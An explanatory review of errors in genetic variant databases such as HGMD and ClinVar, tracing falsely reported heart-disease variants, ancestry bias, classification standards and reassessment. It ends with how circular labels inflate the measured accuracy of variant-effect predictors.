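A harmless variant is equally common in both groups, so the ratio is 1 and its carriers have the same 0.2% risk as everyone else. A weak cause would be more common among patients. Population counts provide p₀ but not p₁, so Andreasen and colleagues ruled out the common variants as sole causes of disease but not as modest contributors. This distinction matters less for families, because if fewer than 1% of carriers are ill, a negative test for the variant is no reason to stop examining a patient's child.

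### Reviewing the entries in ExAC

Lek and colleagues found that the average ExAC participant carried about 54 variants that HGMD or ClinVar listed as disease-causing. About 41 of the 54 were read reliably and had an allele frequency above 1% in at least one population. The team therefore suspected errors in the records rather than in the sequencing.

They used the highest frequency in any one population because an average across populations can hide a variant that is common in one of them. MYBPC3 G278E has an allele frequency of 1.57% among black Americans, but people of African ancestry made up less than 9% of ExAC. If the variant was equally common among those participants and nearly absent in the rest, its average frequency across ExAC would be about 0.14%, low enough for the variant to look rare.

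The team then reviewed the published evidence for 192 listed variants with a frequency above 1%, overall or among South Asian or Latino people, whom earlier databases had covered poorly. Only nine had enough evidence to support a link with disease, usually a mild disease or one that many carriers never develop. 163 qualified as benign or likely benign under the professional guidelines of the time. Laboratory experiments had supported the claims about 18 of the reviewed variants, as they had for OBSCN R4344Q.

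The review did not cover rarer entries, which were also numerous. In well-studied genes for dominant diseases, the average participant carried 0.21 listed variants whose frequency was below 0.1% in every population. That is about one variant for every five people, a much higher rate than that of the diseases themselves. Lek and colleagues attributed the excess to a mixture of false reports and incomplete penetrance. For variants this rare, frequency alone cannot identify which entries are wrong.

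### Manrai and colleagues trace five errors

On 18 August 2016, the day Lek's paper appeared, Manrai and colleagues published an audit that traced a few errors from the population data to the patients and back to the original papers. Of the 94 hypertrophic cardiomyopathy variants that Andreasen's group had found, they picked out the five with an allele frequency above 1% among either black or white Americans. The counts below come from Andreasen and colleagues, and the totals differ because sequencing did not give a usable reading for everyone at every position.

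| Variant | Black American carriers | White American carriers | Highest possible penetrance among black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNNT2 K247R | 598 of 2,203 (27.1%) | 124 of 4,300 (2.9%) | 0.7% |
| OBSCN R4344Q | 316 of 2,070 (15.3%) | 14 of 4,186 (0.3%) | 1.3% |
| TNNI3 P82S | 70 of 1,722 (4.1%) | 1 of 3,802 (0.03%) | 4.9% |
| MYBPC3 G278E | 62 of 1,971 (3.1%) | 1 of 4,110 (0.02%) | 6.4% |
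| JPH2 G505S | 28 of 958 (2.9%) | 19 of 2,375 (0.8%) | 6.8% |

The five variants accounted for 1,233 of the 1,672 carriers (74%), and each was significantly more common among black Americans. The combined frequency of the other 89 variants did not differ significantly between the two groups, so these five entries accounted for most of the excess and for the racial difference in it.

The last column is D/c with a prevalence of 0.2%. A variant could reach its ceiling only if every black patient with the disease carried it. In fact the disease has many genetic causes, so the true figures must be well below these ceilings. (Manrai and colleagues put the ceiling for a variant with an allele frequency of 1% at 0.2, or 20%. That calculation divides the prevalence by the share of chromosomes. About 2% of people carry such a variant, so the ceiling on penetrance as a share of people is about 10%.)

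The ceilings for P82S, G278E and G505S are less decisive by themselves, because a few variants that do cause the disease may have a penetrance of 5% in the general population. But these three would reach their ceilings only if nearly all black patients carried them, which nobody had observed. Manrai and colleagues combined the frequencies with evidence from patients and laboratory tests, applied the classification rules of the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine in Boston, and found that all five variants were unambiguously benign.

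If these variants had misled researchers, they had probably misled laboratories too. Manrai and colleagues predicted that old patient reports would contain the errors and that most or all affected patients would have African ancestry. They searched nearly a decade of the Boston laboratory's records and found the seven false reports, which dated from 2005 to 2007. All the affected patients whose ancestry was recorded had African ancestry.

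Only P82S and G278E appeared in those reports. The laboratory had never tested the genes for R4344Q and G505S in its cardiomyopathy patients, but it did test the gene for K247R, the most common of the five. It had probably recognised K247R as harmless from the start, because more than a quarter of black patients carried it, too many for a rare cause of disease. P82S and G278E were common enough to turn up repeatedly in patients, but too rare to make the laboratory suspect they were harmless.

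Finally, the team reread the papers that had first linked each variant to the disease. None of these studies had explicitly included people of African ancestry, and the studies of the two misreported variants had the fewest controls. Unlike the population counts, these limitations explained how the errors could have arisen.

The audit covered one disease and one laboratory, and its 1% threshold excluded most of the listed variants, so it cannot provide an error rate for genetic testing as a whole. Manrai and colleagues called for further work on other diseases. Anyone could repeat the first step with public data, without recruiting new patients.

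### When matched controls delay a correction

Expert guidelines recommended comparing patients with controls of the same ancestry. This is sound advice for showing that a variant causes disease, because its absence from people of another ancestry means very little. But Manrai and colleagues pointed out that insisting on only matched controls can delay correcting errors.

In their example, G278E, most of the Paris patients were European, so a researcher who wanted to check the result with "matched" controls would naturally recruit Europeans and almost certainly miss the variant again. The 62 black American carriers in the NHLBI data would not count as matched controls for a French study, but they were the best available evidence that the variant was harmless.

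If one copy of a variant is enough to cause a serious disease, it should do so in people of any ancestry, so finding many healthy carriers in one population is evidence against the variant causing the disease in any population. Other genes or living conditions might protect one population, but that explanation would need its own evidence. Manrai and colleagues therefore proposed using sequence data from diverse groups to refute claims about both new and established variants, even when those groups differ in ancestry from the original patients.

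Reference participants of matching ancestry were also scarce for many patients, and a correct match does not help much when the group is small. The 1000 Genomes Project included 66 people of Mexican descent, sampled in Los Angeles. A group of that size has a 48% chance of including a carrier of a harmless variant with an allele frequency of 0.5%, and a 12% chance if the frequency is 0.1%.

### The database after the counts were public

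In 2013, Andreasen and colleagues published the count of 598 black American carriers in a table that included all five variants. By 2016, the Boston laboratory had corrected its two misreported variants, but HGMD still listed four of the five as disease-causing, including K247R.

This delay is easier to understand given that HGMD, as Sharo and colleagues note, does not record variants reported as benign. Its staff do revise entries when new evidence appears, including population frequencies, but someone has to connect that evidence with the old entry. Lek's team reviewed entries one by one and had more success getting them corrected. The team included Peter Stenson, who was first author on a 2009 paper describing HGMD. By December 2015 the source databases had reclassified 126 of the 163 variants that the team considered benign or likely benign. The 192 variants it reviewed probably did not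 include P82S or G278E, because it had selected variants by their frequency overall or among South Asian and Latino people, and these two were common mainly in people of African ancestry.

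## 2013–2026: shared records, common rules and repeated review of variants

From 2013, geneticists checked old entries, such as the one for K247R, more systematically against new evidence. They built a public catalogue that displays each laboratory's classification, agreed on rules for weighing evidence, and set up panels to review variants and whole genes from the beginning. These practices removed many false reports of disease but left many variants classified as "uncertain", especially those from populations that few projects have sequenced.

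### A catalogue that shows disagreement

The US National Institutes of Health created ClinVar in 2013. Laboratories submit their classifications to ClinVar themselves, whereas HGMD's staff collect claims from published papers. Sharo and colleagues report that clinical laboratories supply more than 93% of ClinVar's submissions. ClinVar also accepts "benign" and "uncertain" as classifications, so a laboratory that finds a listed variant to be harmless can put its conclusion next to the original claim. Readers can see who submitted each classification and when, though few submitters explain their reasoning in detail.

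If submitters disagree about a variant, ClinVar labels it "conflicting". It also uses stars to show how thoroughly people have reviewed a classification. A submission without stated criteria has no stars, and one with stated criteria has one. Two stars mean that several such submitters agree, and classifications from expert panels and professional guidelines have three or four. Stars don't measure certainty, so a variant has two if several laboratories agree that its significance is uncertain. Laboratories that agree may not have reached their conclusions independently, since they can rely on the same paper.

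Because ClinVar keeps every claim, old mistakes can linger. A new submission overrides an earlier one only if it has more stars. Otherwise the variant remains "conflicting" until the earlier submitter revises or withdraws the claim, and Sharo and colleagues found that submitters very rarely do either. At the end of 2020, ClinVar still listed one variant in the gene ASS1 as conflicting, although five laboratories considered it benign or likely benign and the only other submission with stated criteria was a 2017 classification of "uncertain". Sharo's group calls these "zombie" classifications and suggests either asking submitters to update them or retiring them.

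### Common rules for weighing evidence

Doctors cannot tell from a list of disagreements which laboratory is right. In 2015, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published joint standards for sorting variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign and benign. "Likely pathogenic" means a 90% chance that the variant causes disease, and "pathogenic" means a 99% chance.

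Under these standards, a laboratory grades each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, then combines the grades using fixed rules. In two examples from *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants*, a variant with one strong, two moderate and two supporting pieces of evidence is classified as pathogenic, and one with two moderate and two supporting pieces as likely pathogenic. Before 2015, researchers could decide for themselves in each paper how much evidence was enough.

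A variant's absence from population databases is moderate evidence that it is pathogenic. A frequency higher than expected for the disease is strong evidence that it is benign, and a frequency above 5% is enough on its own to classify it as benign. The original 5% rule could miss a variant that was common in only one population, so a 2018 revision applied it to each continental population with at least 2,000 sequenced chromosomes.

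Of the five harmless heart variants, K247R and R4344Q have frequencies above 5% among black Americans. P82S and G278E, the two that a laboratory had reported to patients as pathogenic, do not, so a laboratory must first work out how common a variant could be and still cause the disease before it can rule them out as pathogenic.

The standards made laboratories more consistent. Sharo and colleagues cite studies in which agreement between laboratories rose from 71% in 2016 to 84% in 2020. But laboratories can agree on a wrong classification, and some of the 2015 criteria allowed old errors to spread. One criterion treats a variant as more likely to be pathogenic if the catalogue already lists a different pathogenic variant that makes the same change to the protein. If that entry is wrong, it becomes evidence for a second wrong entry. Two other criteria let a laboratory count the conclusion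 of a "reputable source" as evidence without examining the evidence behind it.

For *It Is Not Carved in Stone*, Westphal, Pollmann and colleagues (2022) reassessed 45 variants found in families with childhood heart-muscle disease. The reassessment took place in November 2021, a median of 4.4 years after the first report. Thirteen variants changed class, nine of them from uncertain to benign or likely benign. All nine of those decisions used the reputable-source criterion, which counts somebody else's opinion as evidence, and three used only that and the variant's frequency. The 2015 rules require one strong and one supporting piece of evidence for "likely benign", so those three would have remained uncertain without the criterion. They may well be harmless, since all three lie in TTN, a gene for a giant protein that tolerates many changes, but the reassessment was not fully independent.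 Teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2025) list the criterion as discontinued.

### How common a real cause can be

Laboratories often treated 0.1% as the highest plausible frequency for a variant that causes a dominant disease, regardless of the disease. In *Using high-resolution variant frequencies to empower clinical genome interpretation*, Whiffin, Minikel and colleagues (2017) replaced that figure with one calculated for each disease.

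Let D be the prevalence of the disease, m the largest share of cases that any single variant could explain, f the penetrance and p the allele frequency. About 2p of the population carry the variant, so about 2pf carry it and are ill because of it. These people cannot outnumber the cases that one variant could explain, which are mD of the population. Therefore 2pf ≤ mD, and the maximum credible allele frequency is

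p = mD/(2f).

With m = 1, this is the same argument used to find the excess of carriers in the sequencing projects. Adding m makes the test stricter, because no single variant explains more than a small share of a disease with many genetic causes.

For hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, D is 1/500. The most common known cause, MYBPC3 R502W, appeared in 104 of 6,179 patients, or 1.7%. Whiffin and colleagues took the upper end of the confidence interval, 2%, as m, and 50% as the penetrance. The threshold is then

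(0.02 × 0.002)/(2 × 0.5) = 0.00004,

or one chromosome in 25,000. The allele frequency of G278E among black Americans, 1.57%, is almost 400 times as high.

Low penetrance cannot explain how G278E could be so common and still cause the disease. Solving the formula for the penetrance, f, gives a maximum of about 0.13%, which is below the average person's 0.2% risk, and a variant that causes the disease cannot lower its carriers' risk. This result depends on m, which comes mainly from well-studied populations. A variant can explain a larger share of cases where many people inherited it from the same few ancestors. In Egypt, Allouba, Walsh and colleagues found one MYH7 variant in 3.3% of patients (*Ethnicity, consanguinity, and genetic architecture of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, 2023). Using 3.3% instead of 2% for m would raise the threshold by two thirds, but the frequency of G278E would still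 be far above it.

Applying a threshold this low also requires allowing for chance. G278E has a frequency of 0.0122% among white Americans, about three times the threshold, but this is based on a single copy in 8,220 chromosomes. A variant exactly at the threshold would have a 28% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. Whiffin and colleagues therefore calculated how many copies a variant at the threshold could plausibly have. In the 121,412 chromosomes of ExAC, the expected number is about five, and there is at least a 95% chance of seeing nine or fewer. R502W, with three copies, is below the resulting limit of nine.

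The team then checked 601 variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, without conflicting submissions. Forty-three were too common in at least one ExAC population. For 42 of these, the published evidence was too weak to support the classification, and the team reclassified 20 as benign or likely benign and 22 as of uncertain significance. The remaining variant had convincing evidence of causing disease, but it appeared twice among ExAC's participants of African ancestry, just often enough to fail the 95% test. An occasional failure by chance is expected among 601 variants, so a frequency above the threshold is a good reason to reread the evidence for a variant, but not to discard the variant automatically.

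### Twenty genes lose their support

Reviewing variants one by one assumes that the gene is linked to the disease. That assumption was often unsupported for Brugada syndrome, a heart-rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death and affects about one person in 2,000. Variants that disable the gene SCN5A occur in only about a fifth of patients, according to *Brugada Syndrome* (2025), so researchers looked for other genes. By 2017 they had reported 23 genes in all, and 30 laboratories were selling test panels that covered a median of 11 genes.

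*Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death* (Hosseini, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the 21 genes that had at least two supporting publications and appeared on at least three panels. It used a scoring scheme from the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Genetic evidence earns points according to the study's design, so a large family in which the disease and the variant consistently occur together earns more than a few unrelated patients. Laboratory experiments earn points separately. A total of 1 to 6 points is "limited" support, 7 to 11 is "moderate", and 12 to 18 is "strong", or "definitive" if other groups have replicated the finding.

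Three teams of three scored every gene without seeing one another's results. They read 130 publications and spent an average of 14.5 hours on each gene. All three teams rated SCN5A "definitive" and the other 20 genes "limited". Nine specialists in the disease then examined the evidence and voted unanimously, in a confidential ballot, to lower the 20 genes to "disputed".

The teams had the same papers and scoring rules, so their agreement mainly shows that the result did not depend on who applied the rules. An earlier comparison of patients with healthy people provides separate support. It found rare SCN5A variants in 20.4% of patients and 2.4% of healthy people, but no significant excess of rare variants in any of the 18 disputed genes it covered.

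Researchers had proposed 19 of the 20 disputed genes after testing them as candidates. They chose a gene because its protein could plausibly affect the heart's electrical activity, sequenced it in patients and found a rare variant. But most genes have rare, harmless variants in healthy people too, so a search of enough genes will find some in patients. For 13 of the 19, the original paper described only isolated patients, with no evidence from families and no comparison showing that such variants were more common in patients than in other people.

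As with OBSCN R4344Q, experiments in cells made some of these claims look stronger. The KCNJ8 variant S422L doubled an electrical current in the laboratory, yet one person in 250 carries it, eight times as many people as have Brugada syndrome. Common, harmless variants in heart-rhythm genes can also alter currents in cells, and nobody had shown that the experiments could distinguish disease-causing variants from harmless ones.

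Hosseini and colleagues expect that some of the disputed genes could still gain support, but testing them in the meantime had consequences for patients. Disputed genes contained 6% of the variants that laboratories had submitted to ClinVar as pathogenic or likely pathogenic for Brugada syndrome. Accreditation bodies did not require laboratories to justify the genes on a panel, and the team suspects that competition encouraged longer panels. *An International, Multicentered, Evidence-Based Reappraisal of Genes* (Adler, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) later reviewed the genes reported for long QT syndrome, another disorder of heart rhythm.

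Review of this kind takes a lot of expert time. ClinGen also runs panels that classify individual variants, but Sharo and colleagues found only 41 genes in which a panel had reviewed at least ten variants. More than 3,000 genes are linked to single-gene diseases.

### Counting the implied patients again and again

Sharo and colleagues tested whether ClinVar and HGMD were becoming more accurate by repeating their count of implied patients on archived versions of both databases. Most of the 48 metabolic disorders are recessive, so a person usually counted as ill if both copies of a gene carried a listed variant. For genes on the X chromosome, one variant was enough in a man. The sample was always the same 2,504 adults, so any change in the count had to come from the database. The team expected less than one real case among them.

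| Entries used | People marked ill, 2014 | People marked ill, 2020 | Per 1,000 entries, 2020 | Change in that rate since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar, pathogenic or likely pathogenic | 8 | 1 | 0.22 | −97% |
| HGMD, "disease-causing" | 37 | 11 | 1.9 | −81% |
| HGMD, also including "disease-causing?" | 126 | 157 | 25 | −26% |

The counts leave out variants with an overall frequency above 5%, which the 2015 standards already treat as benign. The ClinVar numbers are small, but the main findings held when the team repeated the analysis with gnomAD, the larger successor to ExAC. ClinVar improved most between 2016 and 2018, soon after the release of both the new standards and the ExAC data, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

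HGMD's stricter list improved partly because its curators changed some labels from "disease-causing" to "disease-causing?". By 2020 they had done this for eight of the 16 variants responsible for the 37 people in 2014. None of the 32 variants behind the broader list's 126 people had moved to a category that does not imply disease. The broader list wrongly marked more people as ill than before, and its error rate fell only because the list grew by about 60%. ClinVar's disease-causing entries moved to lower-confidence labels about six times as often as HGMD's did, excluding changes to "conflicting", a label that HGMD lacks.

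In 2014, HGMD's stricter list marked 37 people as ill, and 25 of them (68%) had African ancestry, compared with 26% of the whole sample. That list marked nobody of European ancestry as ill in any of the three years tested. By 2020 the stricter list no longer showed a significant difference between ancestries, but the responsible variants had only been given question marks, and 94 of the 157 people marked as ill by the broader list had African ancestry. Applying the 2018 version of the 5% rule removed eight variants from the broader list, which reduced the number of people it marked as ill by 62% and left no significant difference between ancestries.

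One ClinVar entry repeats the history of the heart variants almost exactly. Papers from 2002 and 2006 described two patients with a severe metabolic disease who each carried A135T and two other variants in the gene MMAB. Both papers reported that A135T was absent from their controls but did not give the controls' ancestry. In 2016 a partly automated process copied the variant into ClinVar as pathogenic. Its allele frequency among people of African ancestry is about 1%, so about one in 10,000 of them (0.01²) should have two copies. The disease affects fewer than one newborn in 50,000 and is not known to be more common in people of African ancestry. Three laboratories later submitted classifications of "benign" or "uncertain".

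A low rate of correction can mean that few people have checked. ClinVar variants most common in Europeans moved from a definite class to "uncertain" or "conflicting" about twice as often as those most common in people of African, East Asian or Latino ancestry. Sharo and colleagues think this is because most large submitters are in countries with European majorities, where more laboratories see the same variant and can disagree about it.

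The method counts only false alarms. A database that classified every variant as uncertain would mark nobody as ill and get a perfect score, but be useless to patients. The metabolic disorders are unusually well studied because of newborn screening, so the figures may be worse for other rare diseases.

### Better controls in Egypt

Larger databases still represent some populations much better than others. In the gnomAD release that Sharo's group used, 53% of the exomes in the five main ancestry groups came from Europeans and 8% from people of African ancestry. The Middle East, Oceania and much of Africa had little or no representation. Whiffin and colleagues hoped that the US Precision Medicine Initiative, whose cohort is now called All of Us, would help increase sample sizes tenfold, which would distinguish variants with a frequency near one in 100,000 from rarer ones. But a large American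 sample is of limited use to an Egyptian patient unless it includes enough people with similar ancestry.

Allouba and colleagues compared 514 Egyptian patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy with 684 patients in Britain, most of them of European ancestry. Among patients with a rare variant in an established gene for the disease, the best available result was "uncertain" for 59.2% of the Egyptians and 38.4% of the British patients. Relatives cannot learn from an uncertain result whether they need heart examinations.

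The team also sequenced 400 healthy Egyptians and scanned their hearts. One previously uncertain variant, MYBPC3 P102L, turned up in two of them, and the team reclassified it as likely benign. Other variants appeared repeatedly in patients and never in the controls, so the team moved one from uncertain to likely pathogenic and ten from likely pathogenic to pathogenic.

Most rare variants appear in too few people for such a comparison, even with good controls, so the team pooled variants that change one stretch of the MYH7 protein. About 12.5% of the patients had a rare variant there, and none of the 400 controls did. The share of these variants in patients that explain the disease is roughly (OR − 1)/OR, where OR is the odds ratio between patients and controls. This came to 99%. Up to about 0.75% of healthy Egyptians might carry such a variant without one appearing among 400 controls, but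 even at that rate, the share would be about 95%. On this basis, the team moved another 23 variants from uncertain to likely pathogenic.

The new evidence raised the share of patients with a rare variant who had a usable result from 40.8% to 60.4% according to the paper's results section, or to 53.3% according to its abstract. The idea of pooling by region came from an earlier study of mostly European patients, *Quantitative approaches to variant classification increase the yield and precision*, which estimated that it would give usable results to 14–20% more patients. According to that study, international guidelines deliberately put avoiding false positives ahead of finding every real cause. This choice disadvantages patients from little-studied populations more, because less evidence exists to show that their variants meet the guidelines' standard.

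The Egyptian controls also showed that a large database can mislead about a population it barely includes. gnomAD's filter gives the variant MYBPC3 E441K a frequency of at most 0.02% in any of its main populations. Eight of the 400 Egyptian controls carried it, an allele frequency of 1%, or fifty times as high. A larger share of patients than controls carried it (4.7% against 2%), so it may contribute modestly to the disease, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of variants tested.

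### Evidence that does not depend on who was sequenced

Functional assays are laboratory experiments that measure what a variant does to a protein or a cell. They can test variants that no population study has found, which makes them particularly useful for rare variants and little-studied populations. The paper on STK11, for instance, examined 28 variants found in lung cancers. ClinVar had a definite classification for only four, so the study combined assay results with other evidence to try to classify the rest.

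An assay is a useful check only if it reliably separates variants already known to cause disease from harmless ones, and if people then act on its result. HGMD has a poor record of acting on results. In Sharo's study, HGMD had added a question mark to eight of the 12 "disease-causing" variants without an assay by 2020, but all four with an assay kept their status. The assay had found no effect on the protein's function for one of those four, and only a very mild effect for another. HGMD seems to have left the entries unchanged because an experiment existed, whatever it had found.

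Newer classification schemes convert each piece of evidence into points, which makes it easier to weigh an assay against other findings. *Lynch Syndrome* (2026) gives the usual values as 1 point for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong, with negative values for evidence that a variant is benign. A total of 10 or more means pathogenic, 6 to 9 likely pathogenic, 0 to 5 uncertain, −1 to −5 likely benign, and −6 or less benign. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* (2026) applies such a scheme to a gene linked to childhood glaucoma. Prediction software suggested that one variant, Y81N, damages the protein (+2), but the variant is too common for the disease (−4). Its total of −2 makes it likely benign.

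The same paper gives only one point for a variant's absence from population data, which the 2015 standards counted as moderate evidence, worth two points. The reduction is sensible because failing to find a variant in the wrong controls is weak evidence.

Each point roughly doubles the odds that a variant is pathogenic, so counting the same fact twice can greatly inflate them. A strong piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 19, but by about 350 if a laboratory enters it under two headings. ClinGen's panel for TP53, a gene in which variants can cause an inherited cancer syndrome, addressed this in *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification* (2025). Under one of its criteria, healthy relatives who carry a variant no longer count as evidence that it is benign, because another criterion may already cover them. The panel asks instead for a relative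 who has the disease but lacks the variant. The eight-year-old girl in Frazier's family, who was ill without carrying P82S, is an example from heart disease.

A full revision of the 2015 standards was still unfinished in spring 2026. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) describes a points-based draft with flow diagrams to guide reviewers through the evidence. In a talk that April, Laner (2026) listed the draft's goals, which include preventing double-counting and reconsidering the criteria for reputable sources and for absence from population data. ClinGen provides a calculator for trying out the draft but warns against using it for patients.

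### Telling the patient

A corrected entry in ClinVar helps the next person who looks up the variant, but it doesn't help a family with an old report unless somebody contacts them. Manrai and colleagues write that laboratories often inform the referring doctor when they reclassify a variant from pathogenic to benign, but are not obliged to. The doctor then has to find the patient and any relatives who were tested and explain why the earlier result was wrong, which can cause confusion and distrust.

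*Role of Genetics in Diagnosis and Management of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (Abbas, Baba Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes a reanalysis of 530 variants in which 22% changed class, including 53 that went from pathogenic or likely pathogenic to uncertain. Abbas and colleagues recommend reassessing variants every few years and following up with patients.

After such a downgrade, Westphal and colleagues offer the patient a new test, in case the first one missed the real cause. They also recommend heart examinations for relatives who had stopped having them because they did not carry the variant. Those relatives are the hardest to reach, because a doctor told them years ago that they did not need to come back.

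## 2015–2026: prediction models are tested on the same variant labels

Like doctors, developers of AI systems use ClinVar and HGMD. They train models on some entries to predict whether a variant is harmful, and test the predictions on others. A wrong entry can distort an evaluation as well as a diagnosis. Even a correct entry can distort an evaluation if the model was trained on it or if the model's predictions helped to produce it.

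### What a predictor does

A variant-effect predictor is a program that scores how likely a variant is to damage a protein or cause disease. Most predictors deal with missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another. All five of the harmless heart variants are missense variants.

Prediction models judge whether a variant is harmful mainly from evolutionary evidence. If nearly every species has the same amino acid at some position, changes there have probably harmed the animals that carried them, though there are exceptions, such as the harmless variant TNNI3 P82S. Older programs compare aligned sequences from many species, while protein language models are trained on large collections of sequences to predict which amino acids fit at each position. *Leveraging protein structural information to improve variant effect prediction* (Gerasimavicius, Teichmann and Marsh)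 reviews newer models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, that also use the protein's three-dimensional structure. Many predictors are also trained on variants labelled pathogenic or benign, and meta-predictors combine the scores of other predictors.

Evaluators usually test a predictor on a list of labelled variants by calculating its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen pathogenic variant as more harmful than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

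### Two kinds of circularity

In 2015, Grimm and colleagues described two kinds of circularity that inflate these scores. The simpler kind occurs when the same variants are in the training data and the test data. Suppose developers had trained and tested a predictor on HGMD's list in 2015, when it still included TNNT2 K247R as disease-causing. The test would have counted a pathogenic call for K247R as correct and a benign call, which was the right answer, as an error.

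*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* (2022) tested seven predictors with and without variants from their training data. All seven performed notably better when those variants were included, and their ranking changed, so a laboratory could have picked the wrong tool. Outsiders cannot always check for this overlap. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (2022) could not fully check three leading predictors because their developers had trained them on HGMD variants that licensing rules kept private.

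One remedy is to test only on variants added to the databases after the developers collected their training data. Ghosh, Oak and Plon (2017), in *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation*, did this for REVEL, a meta-predictor trained on entries available until October 2015. But new variants often lie in genes that the training data covered, so the second kind of circularity can still occur.

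Suppose a test set contains 100 variants from gene A, 95 of them labelled pathogenic, and 100 from gene B, 95 of them labelled benign. A program that calls every variant in A pathogenic and every variant in B benign is right on 190 of the 200. Its accuracy is 95% and its AUROC is 0.95, although it only uses which gene each variant is in. It would be useless to a doctor who wants to know whether a particular variant in gene A is harmful. If the test set instead had five pathogenic and five benign variants from each gene, the program would get 10 out of 20 right, the same as guessing.

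Real databases are lopsided enough for this to matter. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, tested 60 predictors on 10,456 variants that ClinVar or HGMD had newly classified between late 2021 and April 2023. They removed variants that changed the same amino acid as an older entry. As a baseline, they gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's older entries that were pathogenic. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as the best score based on conservation between species. AlphaMissense reached 0.88.

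The team then kept equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene, which left 2,140 variants in 504 genes. Many predictors, particularly meta-predictors, did worse on this balanced set, but predictors trained without disease labels did not. Balancing may also remove some real information, because some genes tolerate changes better than others.

*Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* (2024) reports the Matthews correlation coefficient of individual predictors, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. FATHMM scored 0.327 on genes whose variants all had the same label, but 0.183 on genes with both labels. MetaLR fell less, from 0.221 to 0.187. The two test sets contained different variants, so circularity may not explain the whole difference.

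Every predictor that Rastogi and colleagues tested did worse when the pathogenic variants came from HGMD instead of ClinVar, and they attribute part of the difference to false reports in HGMD. Only 47 of the 10,456 variants had a ClinVar label that several laboratories agreed on. Nearly every predictor did better on these 47, either because their labels were more accurate or because laboratories agree more readily on variants that are easy to classify.

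### When a prediction helps to produce the label

Even a variant that is new to the database may have a label that depends on the predictor. The 2015 standards let laboratories count a computer prediction as supporting evidence, and later recommendations let some predictors provide strong evidence, worth four points. Suppose a variant has three points from other evidence, which makes it "uncertain". A strong prediction raises the total to seven, which makes it "likely pathogenic". If an evaluator later tests the predictor against that label in ClinVar, the prediction will appear correct.

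Suppose a predictor is right on 80% of 1,000 variants, and laboratories adopted its answer as the label for 200 of them. All 200 labels will agree with the predictor, although about 40 are wrong. If the other 800 labels are correct, the predictor agrees with 640 of those, and its measured accuracy is 84%. Other predictors that make similar mistakes will also benefit.

Rastogi and colleagues could not rule out this effect in their own test. They used only "pathogenic" and "benign" labels and left out the "likely" classes, which probably limits the influence of any single prediction. To measure the effect, evaluators would need to know what evidence supported each label, and the team urges databases to record that evidence.

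Allele frequency creates a similar problem. Laboratories classify variants as benign partly because they are common, so a predictor that uses frequency can reproduce many labels by applying the same rule. The two predictors with the highest AUROC in the 2025 test, ClinPred and MetaRNN at 0.92, both use frequency. The version of BayesDel that uses frequency had an AUROC about 4% higher overall than the version that doesn't, but it did worse when the benign variants were very rare. Doctors need the most help with rare variants, since frequency alone is enough to classify many common ones. ClinPred and MetaRNN also did worse on very rare benign variants but still outperformed most other predictors, so their performance did not depend only on frequency.

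### Whose variants count as harmless

Some developers avoid clinical labels and use population data instead. Google DeepMind trained AlphaMissense mostly on protein sequences and structures, then tuned it using allele frequencies in humans and other primates as approximate labels. The developers reason that a variant many people carry is probably harmless. This avoids HGMD's mistakes, but what the model learns depends on whose DNA researchers have sequenced.

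Suppose a harmless variant has an allele frequency of 0.01% in one population and zero elsewhere. ExAC has a 99.9% chance of including a carrier if that population is non-Finnish European (33,370 participants), but only a 65% chance if it is African (5,203 participants). About a third of such African variants would be missing from the examples of harmless variation, and a model that treats unseen variants as suspicious would be biased against them.

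*Challenges and disparities in the application of personalized genomic medicine* suggested in 2016 that clinical labels may also pass an ancestry bias on to predictors. Predictors trained on clinical databases more often flagged variants that already had a disease annotation, while other predictors produced more of the warnings about variants without one. Most newly found disease-causing variants specific to people of African ancestry will start without an annotation, so predictors trained on clinical databases may miss them.

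The differences do not always favour Europeans. Niroula and Vihinen (2019), in *How good are pathogenicity predictors in detecting benign variants?*, measured how often predictors recognised common variants as harmless. Every tool did worst on Finnish variants. Finland's population was once very small, which made some otherwise rare variants common there. The size of the gap depended on the tool. For VEST, the share recognised as harmless was 11 percentage points lower for Finnish variants than for African ones, while the shares for PON-P2 and FATHMM differed by only 2 points and 1 point between populations.

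In 2024, Pathak and colleagues reported that the scores of predictors trained or evaluated on clinical databases differed by ancestry. Predictors that used no population-level information showed smaller differences. Dawood and colleagues raised similar concerns that year and recommended more laboratory testing of variants.

*Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* (2025) tested 54 tools against two sets of labels and found a significant difference between African and European variants with only one of them. With ClinVar's labels, the tools detected 77% of pathogenic African variants and 74% of European ones, which was not a significant difference. With labels from InterVar, a program that applies the 2015 standards automatically, they detected 66% and 71%, which was. InterVar's labels are themselves predictions, made under standards that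 count other predictors' scores as evidence, so the gap under InterVar's labels could come from the tools, the labels or both.

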